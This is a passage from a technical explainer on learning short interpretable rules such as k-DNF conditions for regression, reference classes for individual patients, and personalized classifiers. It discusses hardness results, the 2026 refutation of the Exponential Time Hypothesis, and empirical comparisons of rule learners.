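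The reduction to learning turns each formula into a labelled sample. A satisfiable formula becomes a sample that some DNF labels perfectly, and a random formula becomes one whose labels are close to coin flips. An efficient DNF learner could tell the two apart because it would find a good predictor for the DNF-labelled sample but almost certainly not for the random one. This is because an efficient learner has a limited number of possible outputs. Suppose a computer can store any predictor the learner might return in 1,000 bits, so there are at most 2^1,000 of them. The probability that a fixed predictor gets at most a quarter of 10,000 coin flips wrong is below 2^−1,250, so the probability that any of the predictors does so is below 2^−250.

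So if the assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm learns DNFs whose number of terms grows faster than log n. Even predicting slightly better than a coin flip is then hard, because a standard technique called boosting can combine many weak predictors into a strong one. The assumption also implies that learning the best "and" is hard when no "and" fits perfectly.

Several results support the assumption. Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which the best assignment of values to the variables satisfies about as many clauses as it would in a random formula. Others proved that two large families of algorithms can't efficiently refute random formulas with noticeably fewer than n^(K/2) clauses. One family searches by fixing variables one after another, and the other replaces the formula with a convex problem.

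Assumptions of this kind can still be false. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz based their first hardness results on a broader assumption about many types of random constraints. According to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted it about a year later. The K-SAT version has not been refuted. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, describes how Daniely and Vardi later lowered the number of terms needed for hardness from just above log n to any number that grows with n, however slowly, under a slightly different assumption.

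### What the 2026 refutation changes

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a well-known hypothesis about the same kind of formula. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which dates from 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. As Lance Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length. Apart from a polynomial factor, the number of steps it needs to decide whether a formula is satisfiable is

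$$2^{O(n/r(n))},\qquad\text{where}\quad r(n)=\frac{\sqrt{\log n}}{\log\log n}.$$

Since r(n) grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis independently.

The algorithm also works on random formulas, so we can no longer assume that refuting them takes exponential time. But Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assume only that it takes more than polynomial time, and the new algorithm is far slower than polynomial. If the hidden constant is 1, the running time for a million variables is about 2^970,000 instead of 2^1,000,000, while n^10 is only about 2^199. And the reduction turns a fast DNF learner into a fast refutation algorithm, but not the reverse.

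Juba's reductions need no hardness assumption, so the refutation doesn't affect them. The NP-hardness results for short conditions and sparse regressions also still hold, because P versus NP remains open. Feige's limit on covering assumes only that some problems in NP have no nearly polynomial-time algorithm, and the new algorithm is far too slow to disprove that.

Results lose their support if they assumed ETH, or a stronger version called SETH, to show that a known algorithm is close to the best possible. One of Fortnow's examples is the search for k nodes that are all linked to one another in a network of n nodes. Under ETH, no algorithm could do this much faster than trying all of the roughly n^k choices. A similar argument would have been a natural way to show that searching through all n^k terms is also close to optimal. That argument is no longer available, although Fortnow points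 out that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true.

The algorithm has no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the standard method in practical SAT solvers.

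Nobody seems to have broken the random K-SAT assumption. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's results up to 7 October, includes work on when random formulas become unsatisfiable, but no title about refuting them or learning DNFs. In April, *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) still derived the hardness of learning DNFs from a related assumption, that certain very simple functions can stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random. But ETH had lasted 27 years when it was disproved, so decades of failed attempts to break such assumptions are weaker evidence for them than they seemed before 2026.

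### Easy to learn but hard to read

These results apply even if the learner may return an unreadable predictor. If it has to return a short DNF, learning becomes hard with far fewer terms. This is called proper learning, because the answer must have the same form as the target. Liśkiewicz, Lutter and Reischuk, in *Proper Learning of $k$-term DNF Formulas from Satisfying Assignments*, report that proper learning is infeasible for any fixed number of terms, two or more, unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Allowing a few extra terms doesn't help. For example, when four terms are enough, finding a DNF with five is still infeasible.

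*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) credits Pitt and Valiant with encoding hard combinatorial problems in the terms. For three terms, the problem is to colour the nodes of a network red, green or blue so that linked nodes have different colours. Give each node its own attribute, and create these patients:

- For each node, a patient inside the group who has every attribute except that node's.
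- For each link, a patient outside the group who has every attribute except those of the two linked nodes.

Given a valid colouring, let the red term require the attributes of all nodes that aren't red. This term covers the patient for each red node. It covers no link patient, because every link has at least one end that isn't red, and the link's patient lacks that node's attribute. With a green and a blue term built the same way, the DNF fits perfectly. Conversely, if three terms fit these patients, you get a valid colouring by colouring each node according to a term that covers its patient. If two linked nodes got the same colour, their shared term would also cover the patient for the link. So finding a three-term DNF that fits is as hard as colouring the network.

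The terms in this proof are very long. Each has 40 literals when 60 nodes are split evenly among the colours. If k and g are both fixed, trying every condition takes polynomial time, so limiting the length of terms also removes this kind of hardness, at least in theory.

The same groups are easy to learn in another form. A k-CNF (conjunctive normal form) is an "and" of clauses, each an "or" of at most k literals, and any DNF with g terms is equivalent to a CNF with at most g literals per clause. To convert it, write one clause for every way of choosing one literal from each term. The patient rule has three terms of two literals, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clauses:

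- over 60, or a city dweller, or a former asbestos worker
- over 60, or a city dweller, or not physically active
- over 60, or from a family with a history of lung cancer, or a former asbestos worker

and five more. A patient must satisfy all eight. To learn such a formula from marked members, start with every possible clause and delete those that are false for some member. For 50 attributes and three literals there are about 160,000 clauses, few enough for a computer to check quickly.

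The result is much harder to read. The patient rule grows from six literals to 24, and three terms of ten literals would become 1,000 clauses. The learned formula may be longer still, because it keeps every clause that no member happened to contradict. A patient fails the rule if any clause is false, so a doctor can rule a patient out by finding one false clause but must check every clause to confirm that a patient is covered. You can describe a typical member by reading out a term of a DNF, but finding even one combination of attributes that satisfies a CNF is NP-hard in general once clauses have three literals, as Liśkiewicz and colleagues note. They also warn that a CNF may be useless in some applications.

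When a group is defined by a few long terms, the form that is easy to learn is a CNF, which people can't read or use. Switching to CNFs doesn't make conditional regression any easier, because an "and" of literals is a CNF with one literal per clause. Searching for CNF conditions is therefore at least as hard as searching for long "ands".

### Asking questions, and friendlier data

DNFs are easier to learn if the learner can make membership queries, that is, choose any case and ask whether it is positive. In *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks*, Alman and colleagues use these queries to find one term of an unknown DNF. Their algorithm starts from a positive case, changes randomly chosen attributes one at a time, and keeps each change only if the case stays positive. As long as this random walk stays within one term, the literals of that term stay fixed and the other attributes soon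 become random. If several walks from the same case stay within the same term, that term consists of the literals their end points share.

Terms overlap, so a walk can move from one to another, and most of the proof deals with this problem. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly longer than polynomial, and produces a list of candidates that very probably includes a true term. The same idea can be used to learn DNFs whose terms all have the same length, and the result is a DNF with only moderately more terms.

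*Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) also lets the learner propose a complete formula and receive a counterexample if it is wrong. The best running time for g terms had been polynomial in n and 2^g since 1992. The paper reduces 2^g to roughly 2^√g. For 1,000 attributes, this raises the number of terms an algorithm can handle in polynomial time from around ten to around a hundred, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

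A hospital can't use these algorithms to find a group in its records. A query might require knowing how well the regression would fit a 67-year-old villager who was identical to a real patient but had never smoked, and the records don't contain that information. Queries are possible when the DNF is meant to explain a computer model, as in Juba and Li's work on loans, because the model produces an output for any input. But some of the invented applicants would be unlike any real ones, so the explanation might depend on cases that never occur.

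The problem also becomes easier if we assume that every combination of attributes is equally likely. A ten-literal term then covers only one case in 1,024, so a learner can ignore long terms without losing much accuracy. Under this assumption, Verbeurgt's 1990 algorithm learns DNFs from examples alone in quasi-polynomial time, and Jackson's 1997 algorithm learns them in polynomial time using queries.

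Liśkiewicz and colleagues achieve proper learning for any fixed number of terms, using only positive examples, if no combination of attributes is more than q times as likely as any other. Their algorithm first learns a CNF, which is easy to learn but unreadable. Then it looks for large "ands" that lie entirely inside the CNF and contain a known positive case, and uses a second sample to select at most g of them, which form the readable condition. But hospital records break the assumption about q. "Over 60" and "under 18" are never true together, so no finite q is large enough.

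Work from 2026 hasn't removed these restrictions. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (2026) concerns the easier task of testing whether an unknown function is close to a DNF. The survey *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) describes efficient algorithms that learn DNFs from quantum examples, which hold many labelled cases in superposition. For ordinary random examples, it mentions an efficient algorithm only for one special kind of distribution.

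### Halfspaces and Gaussian data

Huang and Juba replace terms with a halfspace, so a case belongs to the group if a weighted sum of its features reaches a threshold. They assume that the features follow a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. On arbitrary data, finding a halfspace condition would be at least as hard as finding long "ands". The reduction that proves this requires freely chosen yes/no data, so it doesn't apply to Gaussian features.

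In their version of the task, the prediction is a yes or no instead of a number. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Make a list of sparse classifiers, in much the same way as find-and-eliminate lists regressions.
2. For each classifier, mark the cases it gets wrong.
3. Search for a halfspace that contains few of these errors, by gradually adjusting the weights to reduce a smoother substitute for the number of errors.
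4. Return the classifier and halfspace with the lowest error on a separate sample.

The result applies to homogeneous halfspaces, whose threshold is zero. Gaussian data are symmetric around zero, so such a halfspace covers exactly half of the population. This simplifies the search, because the learner only has to reduce errors, without balancing them against coverage. But the fixed coverage also rules out groups as small as the 12 percent in the patient rule, and small groups are the main reason to use a condition.

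The algorithm guarantees an error of about √opt, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where opt is the lowest error that any allowed pair achieves. The guarantee is about 10 percent when the best pair is wrong for 1 percent of the group, and about 50 percent, no better than a coin flip, when the best pair is wrong for 25 percent. Huang and Juba describe this as the first polynomial-time algorithm for the task with a proven guarantee relative to the best pair when no pair is perfect.

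They also prove a limit for halfspaces with any threshold. Under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of at most

$$\text{opt}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{(\log d)^{1/2+\alpha}}\right)$$

for any constant α > 0, even on Gaussian data. The extra term shrinks very slowly as the number of features d grows, so the theorem mainly excludes algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the best pair. It leaves a wide gap, because √opt can exceed opt by as much as 0.25. A better algorithm may well exist, but Gaussian data don't make every problem of this kind easier. Huang and Juba cite a proof by Hsu and colleagues that even on such data, no efficient algorithm achieves a useful approximation factor for a similar task, checking whether a model treats some halfspace of people unfairly.

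A halfspace can be hard to read because the algorithm may give every feature a different weight. A high value on one measurement can then make up for a low value on another, so no short list of facts explains why a patient is in the group. A halfspace is easier to read if it has few weights and they are all equal. For example, a doctor could use "at least eight of these ten facts" as a checklist. But a halfspace also can't be corrected one term at a time, as a DNF can. If the predictions turned out to be poor for former asbestos workers, the hospital could delete the asbestos term from a DNF without changing the other terms. In a halfspace, changing the weight for asbestos could also move patients in or out of the group who qualified mainly because of their age or smoking.

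## Can a short rule be found for one particular case?

The patient rule makes no prediction for the 45-year-old city dweller. A better search might not change that, because conditional regression looks for a group in which prediction works well, and this patient may not belong to it. But a doctor usually starts with a particular patient who needs a prediction.

A group that contains a given case, and that someone uses to make a prediction for it, is called a reference class. Juba and Li define the task of finding one with a short description. Write x\* for the attributes of the patient in the room. The learner must find a k-DNF c and s-sparse coefficients a with

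$$c(x^*)=1,\qquad \Pr[c(x)=1]\ge(1-\gamma)\mu,\qquad \mathbb E\big[\,|\langle a,y\rangle-z|^p\;\big|\;c(x)=1\,\big]^{1/p}\le\alpha\,\epsilon^* .$$

Here α is the approximation factor, and ε\* is the lowest loss of any allowed rule that covers this patient and at least a fraction μ of the population (or a small preset minimum, if that is larger). Only the first requirement is new, but it also changes what ε\* means. If no allowed rule predicts well for people like the 45-year-old, ε\* might be 10 points instead of 2, and the doctor should see that number next to the prediction.

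Finding the best rule for a single patient is at least as hard as finding the best group overall. Huang and Juba point out that anyone who can do the first can also do the second, by trying a few patients at random. If the best group covers 12 percent of the population, 24 random patients include at least one of its members 95 percent of the time. The hospital then finds the best rule for each of the 24 and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

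Knowing one member of the group doesn't make long "ands" easier to find either. Juba and Li prove this by giving every attribute a partner that is its negation, so that any "and" can be written without negations. They then ask for a rule that covers an imaginary case in which all the attributes and their partners are true. Every "and" without negations covers this case, so knowing the case doesn't help to choose among them.

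### Which group should a patient be compared with?

Philosophers of probability worked on this question long before computer scientists did. Hans Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest reference class for which suitable statistics can be compiled". *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) illustrates this advice with a patient, Eric, who has jaundice. If 80 percent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and the doctor has no statistics for a narrower group that includes Eric, the probability that Eric has hepatitis is 0.8.

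This advice fails if any set of people can be a reference class. For example, we could form a class from Eric and all the jaundiced patients who don't have hepatitis. This class is narrower than "patients with jaundice", and almost nobody in it has hepatitis, so by Reichenbach's rule Eric almost certainly doesn't have the disease. The same method works for nearly any patient and any disease.

Henry Kyburg and John Pollock, who developed Reichenbach's approach, responded by excluding classes defined with an "or". Bacchus and colleagues object that this doesn't remove every artificial class, as Kyburg had noticed, and that it throws away useful information. Suppose a doctor knows that 2 percent of babies who are Eastern European Jews or French Canadians from a certain area have Tay-Sachs disease, but has no separate figure for either group. Without "or" classes, the doctor can't use the 2 percent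 figure for a baby from one of these groups.

The limits on a k-DNF exclude Eric's class in a different way. The definition of Eric's class uses the outcome and singles out one person. The condition in a conditional regression uses only attributes known before the outcome, and a term with two literals will rarely single out one person.

A milder version of the trick is still possible. Suppose the condition is "not over 60" and the regression predicts almost no risk for everyone who meets the condition. The average loss is very low because most of these people are at little risk, but the prediction could be badly wrong for the few heavy smokers among them. A low average loss is good evidence that the prediction is accurate for a particular patient only if that patient is typical of the group.

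Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when neither of two classes contains the other. In another example from Bacchus and colleagues, 15 percent of people with high cholesterol and 9 percent of heavy smokers get heart disease. Fred belongs to both groups, but there is no figure for people in both. Kyburg's system then allows any probability from 0 to 1. Bacchus and colleagues prefer to give up reference classes and count every possible world that fits the doctor's knowledge as equally likely, which combines the two figures. Juba and Li instead favour the class with the lowest loss. This always produces an answer, but a class can have a low loss because its other members are easy to predict.

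### One extra term for the patient

When a condition with few terms exists, Juba and Li need only a small change to greedy covering. Greedy covering discards terms with a high total loss, then repeatedly adds the term that covers the most new examples. If the finished condition doesn't cover the patient, Juba and Li add any remaining term that does. Such a term must exist, because at least one term in the best condition covers the patient, and none of that condition's terms were discarded.

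The condition then has at most g·H(μm) + 1 terms, and its loss is at most about that many times the best possible. With g = 4 and μm = 1,000, the bound rises from 30 to 31. The number of examples needed still grows only with gk log n.

However, this bound is an average over the whole group, and the extra term may be much worse than the rest. The patient rule limits a term's total loss to 240 points, so a term that covers 12 patients with an average error of 20 points just passes. If the rest of the condition covers 120 other patients with an average error of 2 points, the doctor would see an average error of 3.6 points for the full condition, even though the formula is off by an average of 20 points for the patients covered by the same term as the doctor's current patient.

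Adding the term with the lowest average loss among those that cover the patient is a simple precaution that leaves the guarantee intact. The hospital can also show the doctor this term's own loss and how many patients it covers.

### When the patient's term is costly

The red-blue covering algorithm by Zhang and colleagues gives a better bound if the best condition has many terms, but adding a term at the end no longer works. The algorithm minimises the total cost divided by the number of cases covered, and stops once it has covered enough cases.

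Juba and Li illustrate the problem with a condition that must cover at least ten cases. The greedy choice covers ten at a total cost of 10, and the best choice covers 100 at a total cost of 70. The greedy choice is nearly as good, with a cost per case of 1 compared with 0.7. Suppose the condition must also cover a particular patient, and the only term that covers this patient adds a cost of 10,000. The greedy condition then costs 10,010 for 11 cases, or 910 per case, while the best one costs 10,070 for 101 cases, or about 100 per case. The greedy condition's cost per case is now about nine times that of the best, slightly more than the original proof allows.

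The best condition does better because it spreads the 10,000 over more cases. The repaired algorithm does the same:

1. Start with one of the terms that cover the patient.
2. Add the term with the lowest cost per newly covered case, and repeat until the coverage is high enough.
3. Keep adding terms for as long as this lowers the cost per case of the whole condition.
4. Repeat from step 1 for every other term that covers the patient, and return the condition with the lowest cost per case.

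It is safe to stop as soon as another term would raise the average cost per case. Step 2 adds the terms with the lowest cost per new case first, so that cost never falls from one term to the next, and the average can't fall once it starts to rise.

The loss is at most 4√(N·H(m)) times the best possible, where N is the number of possible terms, so the factor still grows roughly with n^(k/2). For the hospital's 5,000 terms and μm = 1,000, the factor rises from about 770 to 880. The main drawback is a longer running time, because the algorithm has to start from each of the 1,275 terms that any one patient satisfies. Juba and Li suspect that a single greedy choice of the patient's term would work too, but find that version much harder to analyse.

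The repair does not help the patient who made it necessary. In the example, the extra cases bring the average loss down to about 100, but the loss on the patient's own term is still 10,000. The fault is in the definition of the task, since the algorithm correctly solves the task as defined. A stricter definition could require a low loss among the cases that share a term with the patient. The patient's group would then be defined by a single "and", much as Kyburg and Pollock wanted. The "or" would still be useful because the other terms would supply more patients for estimating the same regression, just as the combined Tay-Sachs figure draws on two populations.

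### Explaining a classifier's decisions

Juba and Li used the repaired algorithm to find their 3-DNF explanations for the loan data. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted decision trees and a small neural network on 5,635 loans. For each of 1,134 other loans, they looked for a 3-DNF that covers that loan and mostly covers loans with the same label.

They compared the results with LIME (2016) and Anchors (2018), two methods by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. In the table, precision is the percentage of covered loans that the classifier gives the same label, and coverage is the percentage of all loans covered. Each figure is an average over the explained loans.

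| Classifier | Anchors: precision / coverage | LIME: precision / coverage | 3-DNF: precision / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.6 / 10.7 | 81.0 / 21.6 | 82.6 / 33.6 |
| Boosted trees | 96.2 / 9.7 | 81.0 / 20.2 | 82.5 / 35.0 |
| Neural network | 95.6 / 7.6 | 79.6 / 17.3 | 83.5 / 21.0 |

The 3-DNFs did better than LIME on both measures. They were less precise than the anchors, but probably not because of their wider coverage. Juba and Li had asked for the same coverage as the anchors, and the algorithm exceeded it because precision kept improving as it added terms. At equal coverage, the 3-DNFs would presumably have been even less precise.

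Juba and Li see their method's proven guarantee as an advantage over anchors, which can't have one in general because they are "ands" of any length. But 36 attributes allow thousands of terms with up to three literals, so the guaranteed limit on the error is around 1,000 times the error of the best 3-DNF. That limit is below 100 percent only if the best 3-DNF is wrong for fewer than about one in a thousand covered loans.

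The program took about two days to compute a reference class. It can process the different starting terms in parallel, and Juba and Li suggest the simpler method with one extra term when time is short.

The three methods also differ in whether they describe real or artificial cases. As Juba and Li describe it, LIME generates artificial points near the loan, labels them with the classifier, and fits a simpler classifier to those labels. Anchors also samples around the loan, and looks for an "and" with high precision and coverage, often measured on these artificial points. A 3-DNF with a precision of 83 percent describes real loans, and 83 percent of those that meet the condition get the label.

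A doctor who wants to know what will happen to a patient needs real cases. A computer can invent a patient who is identical to the 45-year-old except for having worked with asbestos, and any classifier will label that patient, but nobody can check whether the invented patient developed cancer. Methods that rely on invented cases, such as LIME and Anchors, can therefore explain a model's predictions, while a reference class can also be built from recorded outcomes, without a model.

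Invented cases are better than real ones for finding out which facts a model uses. If city dwellers in the records also tend to smoke, a condition learned from real patients may mention the city even when the model doesn't use it. Changing only the patient's address and running the model again would show that the address makes no difference.

### A separate classifier for each patient

Huang and Juba introduced personalized prediction in September 2025. In this setting, the computer learns a new classifier for every patient. The classifier is sparse and the group is a homogeneous halfspace, as in their work on halfspace conditions, but the halfspace must also contain the patient.

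The search is also similar, with changes that keep the patient inside the halfspace. For each candidate classifier, the algorithm starts with the patient's measurements as the halfspace's weights, which puts the patient well inside. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. If a step would leave the patient outside, the algorithm moves the boundary back until it passes through the patient. This correction never takes the weights further from the best ones, because the best halfspace also contains the patient.

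If the best allowed pair has an error rate of opt within its halfspace, the algorithm guarantees an error rate of

$$O\big(\mathrm{opt}^{1/4}\big)+\epsilon .$$

Ignoring the constant, the error bound is 10 percent when the best pair is wrong for one case in 10,000, and 32 percent when it is wrong for one in 100. The √opt bound that Huang and Juba proved for Gaussian data, when no particular patient is specified, gives 1 and 10 percent at the same two error rates. The constant in the detailed theorem is always more than 3, so the guarantee is no better than a coin flip unless the best pair is wrong for fewer than about one case in 1,300.

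The proof assumes "well-behaved" data. Extreme values must be exponentially rare, the data must not pile up at any point or leave gaps near the centre, and every halfspace that contains the average case must hold a reasonable share of the population. Gaussian, uniform and many other smooth distributions qualify. Most hospital records, however, contain yes/no attributes, which don't qualify because every patient has one of only two values.

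On Gaussian data, every homogeneous halfspace contains half of the population, so as a reference class it is also much broader than Reichenbach's narrowest class.

The method did much better in practice than the guarantee suggests. Huang and Juba tested it on five medical data sets from the standard UCI repository. The table shows the percentage of test patients each method misclassified. The "single sparse" column gives the results of using one two-feature classifier for every patient. A support vector machine (SVM) separates the two outcomes with as wide a margin as possible. The linear version uses a flat boundary, and the other version uses a curved one.

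| Data set | Features | Single sparse | Personalized | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Curved SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman (breast cancer survival) | 3 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 29.4 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 28.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| Hepatitis | 20 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 13.5 |
| Hypothyroid | 20 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Wdbc (breast cancer diagnosis) | 30 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

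Personalized prediction beat the single sparse classifier on four of the five data sets. The improvement is statistically significant at the 95 percent level for the hypothyroid and Wdbc data, but only at 85 percent for diabetes and hepatitis. The hepatitis test had about 52 patients, so the difference there comes from four of them. Huang and Juba consider their method comparable to logistic regression and SVMs, which is fair except on the hypothyroid data, where logistic regression made about half as many mistakes.

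More computing power might improve these results. On the Wdbc data, Huang and Juba built the list of candidates from only 48 of the 379 training cases, because using 128 cases would have taken about 2,300 hours. The list has a candidate for every choice of two features and two cases, so 48 cases and 30 features produce about 490,000 candidates.

### Who checks all the rules?

A doctor can check the two-feature classifier used for a patient, and it isn't a post hoc explanation, because it produces the prediction. But the diabetes test had about 256 patients, and each could have a different classifier and a different halfspace with eight weights. Logistic regression made the same number of mistakes on these patients with a single formula of eight coefficients. An auditor who wants to know how the hospital treats its patients in general would much rather read that formula.

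Different rules for different patients are also hard to justify to the patients. Suppose two people smoke 20 cigarettes a day and receive the same radiation dose, but one gets a prediction based on cigarettes and radiation, and the other gets a different prediction based on age and blood pressure. Each rule is easy to follow, but neither patient can see why the computer chose it for them, because the choice came from comparing hundreds of thousands of candidates, too many for anyone to read.

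Statistical failures are easier to deal with. If each search may fail with probability δ = 0.05, the hospital should expect up to 50 failures among 1,000 patients. Reducing δ to 0.05/1,000 makes even one failure unlikely, and only raises ln(1/δ) from about 3 to about 10 in the formulas for the number of examples. For conditions with few terms, the counting argument holds for every short condition at once, so the hospital can use one sample for all the patients.

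The hospital can also test its collection of personal rules without reading them. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish the choice of a class for one person from the case where two models fit the data equally well but disagree about many people. They argue that data can settle disagreements between such models. Suppose the hospital has a personal risk rule for each patient and one logistic regression for everyone. It groups together the patients for whom the personal rules predict a much higher risk than the regression does, say 20 percent on average instead of 10. If 12 percent of these patients turn out to have the disease, the personal rules overestimate the risk for this group.

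Correcting the predictions for such a group always reduces the average squared error, so the process can't go on forever. Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 examples and 800 rounds are enough to bring two reasonably accurate models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95 percent of people. But correcting a hospital's personal rules this way also makes them harder to read, because the doctor's two-feature formula would come with a list of adjustments for every group in which it had once been wrong.

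The test also can't settle a disagreement between rules about one patient. Two short rules might both cover the 45-year-old city dweller and predict equally well on average, yet give risks of 6 and 15 percent. Roth and Tolbert accept that data can't show which risk is right for this person. A program that returns only the rule with the lowest loss hides the disagreement, so showing the doctor both rules would be more useful.

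## How much accuracy is lost as the bounds tighten?

On small, noisy data sets, short rules often predict about as well as much larger models. On large data sets with complicated patterns and little noise, short rules can do much worse. If a rule doesn't have to cover every case, it can avoid some of this loss by covering fewer people.

### Terms, features and coverage

For a fixed term length k, L(g, s, μ) is the lowest conditional loss of any rule with at most g terms, at most s features and coverage of at least μ. Lowering g or s, or raising μ, can only remove rules from the allowed set, so it can't reduce L.

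In the earlier example where the patient formula works badly for the asbestos group, dropping the asbestos term cuts the loss from 2 points to 1, but also cuts coverage from 12 percent to 9. To keep 12 percent coverage with only two terms, the hospital has to broaden one of them, for example by dropping "over 60" from the smoking term. That could bring in many younger smokers whom the formula fits badly.

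L describes the best rule for the whole population, but the hospital has to choose its rule from a sample. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, use a standard way of splitting a classifier's error to study what this does. Approximation error is the error of the best classifier of the allowed form. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a different one because of chance patterns in the sample. If people accept only readable classifiers, the approximation error can rise but never fall. The worst-case bound on the estimation error can only get smaller. This bound is of order

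$$\sqrt{\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where V is the VC dimension of the allowed classifiers, so restricting them helps most when m is small. Depending on which change is larger, accuracy can fall, stay the same or improve.

The same thing happens in regression. Suppose the hospital already knows the group, the 20 features are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and unpredictable noise adds 4 to the variance of the outcome. The best regression on all 20 features then has a squared error of 4. Suppose also that the best regression on the five strongest features has an error of 4.1, and the best on the two strongest has an error of 4.4. If the hospital chooses s features in advance and fits their coefficients to N covered patients by least squares, the expected error on new patients is the best error for those features times (N − 1)/(N − s − 1).

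| Covered patients | 2 features | 5 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.64 | 4.70 | 8.21 |
| 120 | 4.48 | 4.28 | 4.81 |
| 1,000 | 4.41 | 4.12 | 4.08 |
| no limit | 4.40 | 4.10 | 4.00 |

The regression predicts best with two features when it has 40 patients, and with five when it has 120. Using all 20 features is best only when the condition covers more than about 620 patients. If it covers 12 percent of the patients on record, that requires nearly 5,200 patients on record. Choosing the features from the same data would add more error.

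Increasing the coverage μ can raise the best achievable loss, but it also gives the regression more patients to learn from. A hospital with few records might therefore predict better for a slightly broader group, even if no formula fits that group quite as well.

Dziugaite and colleagues also discuss optimisation error, which arises when an algorithm fails to find the best rule for the sample it learns from. This error can be large for short conditions, because the guarantee for greedy covering allows a loss many times the lowest possible. If a learned rule with few terms predicts badly, the cause may be the search rather than the limit on terms.

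### Where the 2-DNF rules won and lost

Hainline and colleagues measured how error changes with coverage on four LIBSVM data sets (Boston housing, Body fat, Space and Cpusmall). They used a third of each set for training and the rest for testing. They learned a 2-DNF from the training data, fitted a new regression to the training cases it covered, and measured that regression's error on the test cases that satisfied the 2-DNF. They compared the results with those of El-Yaniv and Wiener's selective regression.

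The 2-DNF rules did better than selective regression on Boston housing, but on the other three datasets they generally did so only at coverage below 0.5. Hainline and colleagues had expected a similar pattern. Selective regression starts from a fit to all the data, so it can miss a small group for which a different regression works better. At high coverage, the task is mostly to leave out the worst cases, which is easier for selective regression because it can leave out almost any set of cases, while a 2-DNF has to describe all the cases it keeps.

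The results are encouraging for groups as small as the one in the patient rule, but they are not strong evidence. Boston housing has only 506 cases. A third of that is 169, and a condition that covers 20 percent of those leaves about 34 cases for the regression. Hainline and colleagues also present the results as curves and don't state how large the differences are.

### Rule learners from 2026

Newer rule learners usually predict for everyone, so their results mostly show how much accuracy is lost by limiting terms and literals. *TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) trains a small neural network, then converts it into rules. Each node can use only a few yes/no attributes. After training, a program tries every combination of a node's inputs and writes the node as a short DNF. The DNF matches the node on every combination that occurs in the training data, and can output either value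 on the others. The final prediction is a weighted sum of these DNFs and of single attributes.

The researchers tested the method on 28 data sets, of which 14 had yes/no outcomes, seven had outcomes in several categories and seven had numerical outcomes. They compared it with other rule learners and with TabM, a strong neural network for tables of data. The next table shows some of the results. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, and R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains.

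| Data set | Cases | Measure | TT-Sparse | Literals | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | AUC | 0.821 | 14 | 0.796 |
| Heart disease | 918 | AUC | 0.931 | 11 | 0.924 |
| COMPAS | 4,966 | AUC | 0.730 | 9 | 0.731 |
| Bank | 45,210 | AUC | 0.910 | 112 | 0.935 |
| Jungle | 44,819 | AUC | 0.892 | 262 | 0.997 |
| Covertype | 423,680 | AUC | 0.855 | 194 | 0.980 |
| Boston housing | 506 | R² | 0.857 | 77 | 0.904 |
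| Bike rentals | 17,379 | R² | 0.696 | 299 | 0.955 |

On the first three sets, rules with about a dozen literals match TabM. On Jungle, Covertype and the bike data, the rules have hundreds of literals and still do much worse than TabM. TT-Sparse scored below TabM on all seven regression sets. Among the readable methods, it ranked first on average for both kinds of classification and just behind an older method, RuleFit, for regression.

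Soegeng and colleagues measure complexity by the total number of literals and regard rule sets with more than 50 as unintelligible, citing experiments by Lage and colleagues. But those experiments used lists of at most ten lines and found no significant effect of length on accuracy, so the threshold has little support. Even by this standard, the best version of TT-Sparse produced intelligible rule sets on only eight of the 28 data sets. Soegeng and both colleagues are affiliated with Implicant, a company that uses TT-Sparse commercially.

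Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, limit both the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Their tests used limits of 3 to 12 rules and 3 to 5 conditions per rule. Their main algorithm takes many rules from an ensemble of decision trees and discards any that are too long or not accurate enough. It then repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most cases and drops the rules that overlap with it too much.

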